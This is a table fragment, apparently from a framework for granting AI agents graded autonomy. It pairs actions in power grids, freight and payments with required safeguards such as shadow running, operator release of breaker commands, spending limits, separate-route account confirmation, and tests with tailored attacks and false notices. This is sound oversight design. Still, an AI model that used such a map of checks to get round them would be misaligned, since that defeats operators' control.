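| Power grids | Schedule a maintenance outage | 3 | A year of shadow running, with a measured rate of missed problems |
| Power grids | Open or close a breaker | 3, with an operator releasing each command | An N-1 check that uses independent measurements, and outside tests with tailored attacks |
| Power grids | Control a fleet of home batteries | 3 | A limit on the fleet's total change in power, a trial on a few devices first, and a tested way to cancel commands |
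| Freight | Quote a price | 4 | 300 clean drafts, with a minimum price and a daily limit on total value |
| Freight | Change a driver or delivery address, or issue a release code | 3 | Confirmation through contact details recorded before the change, and tests with realistic fraud |
| Payments | Make a small purchase | 4 | A mandate that fixes the item, payee and maximum, and tests with false product claims |
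| Payments | Pay an existing supplier | 4 | 3,000 clean drafts, a match with the order and delivery, and one running total for all agents |
| Payments | Pay a new or changed account | 3 | A hold until staff confirm the account by a separate route, and tests with false notices |
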